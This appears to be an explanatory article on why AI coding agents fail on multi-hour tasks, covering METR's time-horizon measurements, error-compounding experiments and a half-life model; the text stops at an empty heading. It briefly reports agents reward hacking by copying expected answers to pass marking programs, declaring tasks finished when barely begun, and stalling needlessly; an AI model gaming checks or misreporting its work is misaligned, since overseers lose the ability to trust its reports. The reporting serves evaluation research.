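# Why AI coding agents fail on multi-hour tasks

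## What a coding agent is and what a three-hour task means

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, run and fix software with little supervision. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A coding agent connects the model to a computer, so that its text can open files, edit code and run programs, and sends the results back to it as text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer types a request, for example for a new feature or a bug fix, and the agent works on it until it reports that it has finished.

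Critics often say that on work that would take a skilled person about three hours, coding agents waste computation, pile up bugs, fail to notice that they are off course, and so do worse than an inexperienced employee. To judge this complaint, we need to know what happens during a run, what "three hours" refers to, and which agents the critics mean, because those of mid-2025 and those of late 2026 differ a great deal.

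### One bug fix, step by step

*Composition, not inheritance*, an anonymous guide to agent software, sketches a run in which a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a website's login code. The project has 12 automatic tests, small programs that each check one behaviour and report a pass or a fail. The model first requests the file that handles logins, and the software around the model fetches it. The model then requests an edit that replaces a loose equality check with a strict one. (In some programming languages, the loose check converts values of different types before comparing them, which often causes bugs.) It then runs the tests. Eleven pass, but the one that checks that the site rejects expired logins fails, and the output includes its name. The model requests another edit, which changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in a comparison of expiry times, and runs the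 tests again. All 12 pass. The model's next message requests no tool, so the software treats the job as finished.

In each turn of this loop, called a step, the model reasons about what it has so far, takes one action and sees the result. The login repair took five steps (read, edit, test, edit, test). The full record of an agent's steps on a task is called its trajectory, and researchers read trajectories to find where a failed run went wrong.

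The failing test showed that the first edit was incomplete, so no person had to. The guide credits much of the success of coding agents to this automatic, objective feedback, which an agent doing historical research would lack. But tests catch only the faults they check for. If nobody had written the test for expired logins, every test would have passed after the first edit, and the agent would have stopped and reported success with the fault still in place. A failure like this, which produces no error message or which the agent presents as finished work, is called a silent failure.

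A coding agent has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model only proposes actions. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that carries out those actions, returns the results and manages what the model remembers. Writers use different terms for these parts. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares the model to an engine and calls the scaffold an "agent harness". The developer Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the scaffold to a body, and uses "agent" for the scaffold alone.

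Lynch puts most of the blame for failures on scaffolds, arguing that they have stagnated while models improved. For example, when asked to protect shared links with a passphrase, a change of about 1,500 lines, the scaffold OpenCode split the job into ten subtasks and worked through them one at a time, although Lynch thinks they could easily have run in parallel. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the fault is the scaffold's, because the model also influences how a job is divided. Published measurements usually describe a model and scaffold together, so the same model could score differently with a different scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

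Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. *Inside a Coding Agent* (Codemia, 2026) describes a basic design in which the scaffold appends every result to one growing log. In this design, the log is the model's only memory, and it holds the contents of the files, the latest test output and the record of what the agent has already tried. The log of the login repair is tiny, but the log of a long job fills with source files, error messages and abandoned attempts. Once it outgrows the window, the scaffold has to cut or summarise something. The model loses whatever is dropped unless a copy exists in a file, and agents do not reliably make such copies. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026), a developer's diary, records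 that the agents would run a data analysis and extract the tables but almost never saved the code behind them unless the developer asked.

### Whose three hours

A "three-hour task" is one that takes a person about three hours to complete. METR measures this by hiring people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and averaging the times of those who succeed. It uses a geometric mean, which is less distorted by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

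A task's length does not depend on how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person would build up by trial, and they look up less. A three-hour task may therefore take an agent well under three hours. An agent can also run for a long time and do almost no work. Lynch started a long job before going to bed and found in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what to call a branch (a named line of work in the project's version history) and had waited all night for the answer.

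The timings come from METR's contractors, who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. They are unfamiliar with the particular project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that set out METR's method, specifies a person who knows the field but has no "task-specific context". In later guidance, METR compares this person to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

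Someone who already knows the code can be much quicker. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by tuesdaybornwhale, recounts a comparison METR made on a handful of issues from one of its own code repositories. Outsiders took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained the code. At those ratios, a maintainer would need between 10 and 36 minutes for work that takes an outsider three hours. A few issues in one repository are weak evidence for the exact ratio, but METR accepts that maintainers are faster and says that its durations probably overstate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in an everyday job. An agent that can manage three-hour tasks by this measure may therefore take over far less than three hours of a long-serving employee's day.

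The label is also approximate because skilled people differ in speed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to see how much this matters. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals differ, the estimates of how long a task agents can handle would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. "About three hours" is therefore a rough grade of difficulty, and small differences around it mean little.

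The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR counts a set of 1,000 separate hour-long mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour without speaking to each other. For the same reason, it rules out searching an enormous text for a few particular facts. The typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The login repair would become such a task if the corrected expiry check locked out users of the mobile app, and the fix for that slowed down every page on the site. Choosing a sensible next step would then depend on knowing why the expiry check was changed.

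The main reason to expect agents to struggle with long tasks is that later steps depend on earlier ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. An agent may therefore fail a three-hour task even if it can perform each action well in isolation.

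### The complaint in four parts

The complaint combines four claims, which tend to come from different people. Some can be true while others are false. For example, an agent could be very expensive and still write sound code.

*Agents waste computation.* Fortune (2026) reported in July that firms such as Uber had limited their AI spending, and that the bank UBS judged token costs a real concern for roughly 60% of organisations. A large bill is weak evidence of waste, though, since a long and successful run also uses many tokens. Showing waste requires cases where extra tokens did not improve the result, or where a cheaper method would have produced the same one. In a small example from Lynch, an agent that has to check 50,000 lines of code for a particular pattern uses the slow, expensive model it is already running, when a cheap model would be good enough.

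*Their bugs accumulate.* All programmers write bugs, so this claim has to mean that existing faults make further faults more likely and that quality declines as the work goes on. A steady error rate would also make long tasks fail more often than short ones, because a long task offers more chances to go wrong, so a fair test has to separate the two explanations. Complaints from practice seldom separate them. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* reports growing doubts in the software industry about handing all coding to AI, with reliability among the reasons, but that could fit either explanation. The two-week diary is more specific. When its author reported failures, the agents ran tests for them but did not save those tests for later use unless told to, so a fault that had already been fixed could return unnoticed.

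*They do not correct course.* In the login repair, the agent did correct itself, one step after a test identified the problem. The dispute is about runs where the sign of trouble is late, faint or absent. According to the diary, agents often finished a repair without rerunning the relevant tests. Lynch recalls that in early 2025 agents often declared a task finished when they had hardly begun the work. To test the claim, a researcher has to go through the trajectory of a failed run, find the mistake that in hindsight decided the outcome, and check whether the agent ever recovered from it. It also helps to know whether anything the agent saw revealed the mistake, because an agent that saw an error message and continued has a different problem from one that needed better tests to detect the mistake.

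An agent that fails a three-hour task has done worse than a competent professional who is new to the project, which is the kind of worker METR uses as its reference. It has not necessarily done worse than someone new to the profession, since a trainee might have needed two days for the same task, or failed as well. Even METR's professionals sometimes failed, and the averages leave out their failed attempts. People who hand out work naturally compare agents with employees. Lynch remarks that a human employee who sat idle for a whole shift over such a superficial question would soon be out of a job. Professional evaluators use a similar standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) uses tasks from the research group Epoch AI to compare models with what the group calls its "employee standard". The result could be different over a quarter than on one afternoon's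 task, because after a month an employee knows the code and the colleagues, while an agent with no memory beyond its log has to learn the project again for every new job.

The age of the evidence matters for all four claims. METR measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR put this at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a three-hour task was just past the point where success was as likely as failure. METR later enlarged its set of tasks and measured many newer models, and on 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The journalist Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by then the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,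 could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the November set of tasks are estimates, however. Three-hour tasks are now well within reach when they come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result, but much ordinary work has neither. METR (2026) lists poorly defined goals and general messiness among the ways real work differs from its tests, and the investor Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring steers test designers towards clear-cut problems. A weakness that researchers documented in a 2025 model may since have disappeared, or it may persist in longer or more loosely specified tasks.

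## METR's timed tasks: how often agents fail at three hours

METR gives the same tasks to people and agents, so its results are the closest to a direct measure of how often agents fail at three-hour tasks. In August 2025 the best agent failed about half the time. By early 2026 the best public models failed a little more than a quarter of the time, and by November 2026 the rate had probably fallen to between one in seven and one in ten. These rates come from the curve METR uses to summarise its results, and they apply only to tasks with clear instructions and an answer a program can mark.

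### From timed tasks to agent runs

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. They range from looking up a fact to projects that take more than eight hours, and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe a task as having written instructions, a field for the answer, and a program that marks the answer as a success or a failure. A task might be to write a particular function, or to train a program that sorts items into categories. Nobody judges whether the agent's code is well written, so a project's maintainers could still reject work that passes.

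About four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had to use an expert's figure instead, for instance because too few people succeeded.

The agent then attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time, with a limit on tokens and running time. According to METR, these runs, more than a thousand in total, take about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the test software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to check the results. One check is whether the agent had enough tokens, since a limit that was too low could look like a lack of ability.

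METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the marking program without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer and copying it. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff pick out suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. When METR revised its task set for the January update, it rewrote or dropped tasks that had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had errors in their marking programs.

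At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The change gives a little evidence on Lynch's view that scaffolds cause most failures. METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria, which METR took as a sign that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the enlarged set, the differences nearly vanished. The 50% horizon for o3 was 116 minutes under one system and 119 under the other. Switching between these two systems therefore matters little here, though a much better scaffold might still help a lot.

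### Reading the curve at three hours

METR compares each agent's successes and failures with the human completion times of the tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve called a logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human completion time of a task, h₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h₅₀, the logarithms cancel and the formula gives one half. The logarithms are to base 2, so their difference is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

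Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If its 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, which is three doublings shorter, the odds of success would fall from four to one at 1.5 hours to one to one at 12 hours. Three doublings would then divide the odds by four, so b would be ln(4)/3, or about 0.46, and each doubling would multiply the odds by about 0.63. Three hours is one doubling above 1.5 hours, so the odds there would be 4 × 0.63, or about 2.5 to one, which is a 72% chance of success.

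The answer does not depend heavily on the assumed 80% horizon. In its original study, METR found that 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as 80% horizons. With that ratio instead of eight, the chance of success at three hours would be 77%.

The same calculation works for GPT-5, whose original 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, gives METR's 80% horizon for the model as 25 minutes. The table shows the success rates that the two pairs of horizons imply.

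| Human completion time | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Model with a 12-hour horizon (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 58% | 80% |
| 3 hours | 44% | 72% |
| 6 hours | 31% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 21% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 39% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails one in five tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and sometimes succeeds on ones that take three working days. The formula describes this decline but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is the constant-hazard model, in which an agent is equally likely to make a ruinous mistake in every minute's worth of work.

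To estimate how uncertain each horizon is, METR randomly resamples its tasks and the agents' runs many times, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For Opus 4.6, this range is 5.3 to 66 hours. If b stays the same, the chance of success at three hours is 59% at the bottom of the range and 89% at the top. So the agent probably succeeded on more than half of three-hour tasks, but the data do not show whether it failed on about 40% of them or about 10%.

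The range for GPT-5's horizon was 68 to 281 minutes, and three hours is well inside it. When METR re-estimated GPT-5's horizon on the enlarged set of tasks, it rose from 138 minutes to 214. With the same b, this raises the chance of success at three hours from 44% to about 54%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to random variation between runs. Whether GPT-5 usually failed or usually succeeded at three hours therefore depends on which set of tasks is used.

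Small choices in the calculation also affect the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The effect on older models was smaller.

### Why 50% does not mean a coin toss

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This falls between two patterns that would each produce a 50% success rate: having an even chance on every task, and always solving half of the tasks while never solving the other half.

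If every run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. For GPT-5, this happened on roughly two-thirds of the tasks. Across 26 models and all 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that a given model's runs on a given task all agreed in 83% of cases. The fitted curve predicts about 60% if each run is independent, which is well above 3% because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The actual agreement is higher still because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Two tasks may both take a person two hours even though only one includes something the model cannot do.

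This affects how much a user can gain by retrying. If GPT-5 could attempt each of these tasks as often as it liked, with a reliable test to show when it had succeeded, its success rate would rise from about a half to about two-thirds, because it would eventually solve the tasks it now solves only some of the time. It would probably still fail the remaining third, and further attempts would only waste tokens. A user can avoid much of that waste by learning which kinds of task the agent always fails, but this takes experience because they can't tell from a task's length.

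The split also matters for the claim that agents do not correct course. If an agent fails a task in all six runs, it may lack a skill the task needs. If it succeeds twice and fails four times, it evidently has the skill, and something went wrong during the failed runs. Only failures of this second kind are clear evidence that the agent went off course.

Mixed results may be more common on longer tasks. Cotra's post reports that METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. Just over half of these tasks therefore had mixed results, compared with about a third for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours. The comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only 19 long tasks and the models were different. Still, an agent that solves 14 of 19 very long tasks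 at least once has a good deal to gain from more attempts, if someone can tell which attempts succeeded.

### How far to trust the numbers

The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. In the January set, 31 tasks had human times of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. With so few long tasks, each result also has a larger effect on the measured horizon. At six runs per task, there are 186 runs, and if reviewers missed a handful of cheats among them, a strong model's measured horizon would be too long.

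Problems with the longest tasks can distort the estimate at three hours, because a single curve with only two adjustable parameters, h₅₀ and b, has to fit tasks of every length. If a new model solves a few more very long tasks than its predecessor and does equally well on short ones, the curve becomes flatter and can predict a lower success rate on short tasks. METR acknowledges that an improvement on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon for this reason, and says that it originally included the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the estimated success rate at three hours comes from this less certain part of the curve.

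Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, goes further and claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If so, the slope in the worked example is also wrong, and so is the 72% figure that depends on it. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis is more reassuring. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve, which nearly matched METR's for the strongest models. Both curves rely on the same tasks, so their agreement can't be used to rule out mistakes in the human times.

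The flexible curve did differ on short tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for AI. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models. Around three hours, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to the steady one METR assumes, so human time is a better measure of difficulty there than around ten minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation could change again beyond about 30 hours, where their data end.

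METR's recorded human times for hard tasks are probably too short, because the averages leave out people who gave up or got the task wrong, and who might have needed much longer. If so, an agent that solves one of these tasks gets too little credit. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account in a robustness check of November 2026, the agents' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the human times also widened the ranges around the horizons by 14%.

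These changes moved the doubling time of horizons by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all the human times alike shifts the horizons of old and new models together. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR tends to hire stronger people for harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

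The growth also appears with other curve shapes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves give the same trend. Future growth is much less clear. Moss fitted four statistical models to METR's data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

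### November 2026: a working week, with a marking program

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best agents could not do. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original measurements had taken people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

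The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a new set of far longer and more open-ended tasks. It places the best models' horizons at about a working week and finds that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. At that pace they grow about tenfold in a year. The two findings are roughly consistent, since 15 months of growth at this rate from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 gives about 41 hours.

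It is less clear whether the pace has quickened recently, because the estimate depends heavily on the starting date and the tasks. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling every seven months. The January update put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure was about 110 days.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should succeed at about 85% of three-hour tasks if the curve is as steep as in the example for early 2026, and about 90% if its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The best agents of late 2026 should therefore still fail at some three-hour tasks, but it is no longer true that they usually fail at tasks of this kind.

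Models do less well on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests from the November update. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

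However, models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, the best models are around the bar on a task that METR's own staff do as part of their job, while on tasks with automatic marking they can handle a week's work about half the time.

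One likely reason for the gap is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer within moments. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may be ill-defined or take months to show. Performance on such tasks is also hard to measure because people have to judge each result, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

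AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam estimated the size of the gap by comparing the companies' internal results with the horizons METR's method would be expected to give for the same models. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Taken at face value, the OpenAI ratio would make a three-hour job at the company as hard for an agent as a METR task of about 100 hours.

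That ratio is probably a poor guide to the size of the gap. Naam's comparison uses horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, rather than horizons METR measured. They are also for the 80% success level, where METR's estimates are least certain. But a far smaller ratio would still matter. If real work were only five times as hard as its length suggests, a three-hour job would be like a 15-hour METR task, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail it about a third of the time.

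## A controlled test of how errors accumulate

METR's curves show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not why. The simplest explanation is that every step brings another chance of a mistake, so even a very reliable agent will eventually make one. In a controlled experiment from 2025, models that were almost perfect at a single step failed sooner than this explanation predicts, because their earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Models trained to reason before answering did not show that effect, but in tests from 2026, length harmed them in another way. On METR's tasks, a constant failure rate fits the best recent models poorly, and one likely reason is that some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length.

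### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, this is 90% over ten steps and 37% over 100. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. When p is close to 1, the formula is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete about ten times as many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this makes progress easy to underrate. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps.

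The formula assumes that agents never fix their errors, but the agent in the login example fixed its first edit as soon as a test failed. If an agent catches and fixes a share c of its errors, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 99% and c at 90%, this is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as for an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and fixes nothing. Fixing 90% of errors therefore lengthens the run tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. Because fixing errors multiplies the length by 1/(1 − c), raising c from 90% to 95% doubles it, just as raising c from 0 to 50% does.

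*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) provides a rough estimate of c. It planted an error partway through a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model openly corrected the error in about 27% of cases, reached the right answer without openly correcting it in 45%, and got the answer wrong in 28%. If only open corrections count as repairs, a 69-step agent could manage about 95 steps. If every harmless error counts as repaired, it could manage about 250. However, these errors were within single answers, and an agent's mistake in a file may cause damage much later.

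A model's accuracy is partly separate from its ability to recover from errors. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested ten models on chains of checkable tasks. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from the most errors, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing only moderately long chains.

With enough checking, very long runs are possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. Without error correction, a system would need an error rate below about one in 1.4 million per step to have even a 50% chance of doing this. This system generated at least three answers for every step and chose among them by vote. Voting doesn't remove errors that the answers share. It also suits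 a puzzle with a definite right move at each step better than a software project, where several designs may be acceptable and a bad one may go unnoticed for hours.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "cloud" (12) and "table" (−5), the correct replies are 12 and 7.

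The experiment covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

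The models stayed close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of the total while also looking up numbers.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the turns went by. Because an early mistake did not make later turns count as wrong, the fall means that the model's error rate per turn rose.

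Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

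Larger models kept going for many more turns. The largest, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so size largely solved the problem of length. But errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Training models to reason before answering did solve the problem on this task. Qwen3 models trained this way were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step wasn't enough, since Gemma 3 models given that instruction still got worse as the planted errors increased.

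Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models could not get past six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the compounding formula, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 99.8%. That difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step let GPT-5 handle a list 18 times as long.

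Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their total each turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but only because the task never requires anything older than the latest total.

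It is uncertain how far these results apply to agents, which choose their own actions and can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in failed runs from three agent tests, using runs that other researchers had already annotated. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures resembled self-conditioning in a test of general assistants, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household chores. None of these was a coding test, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps in such runs is subjective.

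### Tests on newer models

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) confirmed on a wider range of problems that errors in the context do harm. They placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models and tested the models on eight kinds of reasoning problem. Accuracy dropped by 10–20%, and the new answers tended to repeat the structure of the failed ones. The effect persisted when the models received outside feedback, and even when they had successfully checked the earlier attempt. This matters for coding agents because a failing test shows the agent that an edit was wrong, but the edit and the reasoning behind it usually stay in the log.

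This appears to conflict with the finding that reasoning removes the effect. One possible explanation is that a model can ignore old totals and redo the sum, whereas a failed attempt at a hard problem contains ideas that seem worth reusing.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) covers a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measures how well a model's usual accuracy on a problem predicts its accuracy after two wrong answers of its own. On spatial reasoning problems, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-4.1, high usual accuracy on a problem gave almost no protection against the effect of earlier wrong answers. Usual accuracy was a better predictor for the two reasoning-capable models, although a high correlation does not rule out a drop in accuracy on all problems.

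Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that task length itself also harms reasoning models. The tasks were chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. Zhao tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task.

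In a second experiment, Zhao looked only at runs of Qwen3-8B that had made no error in the first 18 steps. Over the next six steps, 1.8% of them failed if the chain ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed if it continued to step 48, so past mistakes can't be the main reason for the difference. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though these added only 144 tokens. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, errors fell to about the level of a short chain. An agent might benefit in the same way from starting afresh halfway through a job, if the work so far has been verified.

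In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly small or older models. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded over four links, but in only 67% of runs over eight and 27% over 16. If errors compounded at a constant rate, doubling the length from eight to 16 would square the success rate, giving 45%. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% to 13%, also below the 76% that a constant rate would give. Mittal still describes the overall pattern as compounding at a constant rate, and uses it to predict success on longer jobs. Those predictions are unreliable. Mittal's figure for average accuracy, 61% per step, would give a 2% chance of completing eight steps, not the 42% that the paper projects.

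Mittal also found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues saw when they deleted old turns. Deleting text removes old mistakes, but it also removes useful notes that a coding agent often needs.

### A half-life for agents

The compounding formula counts steps, whereas METR counts human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected the two with the constant-hazard model, which gives every minute's worth of human work the same risk. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is then

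P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two.

This model has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322h. When Ord proposed the model, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes and METR's estimate was 15, which is close given the noise in the data.

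The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6. A 12-hour half-life implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. The figures in METR's March 2026 analysis imply about 1 hour 10 minutes with its standard curve, and about 1 hour 36 minutes with a version that gives every model the same slope. The table compares the half-life model with the S-shaped curve from the earlier example, which passes through 80% at 1.5 hours.

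| Human completion time | Half-life of 12 hours | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 80% |
| 3 hours | 84% | 72% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 39% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 28% |

The agent does worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and better on long ones. It fails more than a quarter of three-hour tasks, rather than the predicted sixth, but its success rate does not drop sharply at two or four times its horizon.

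### What could explain the gap

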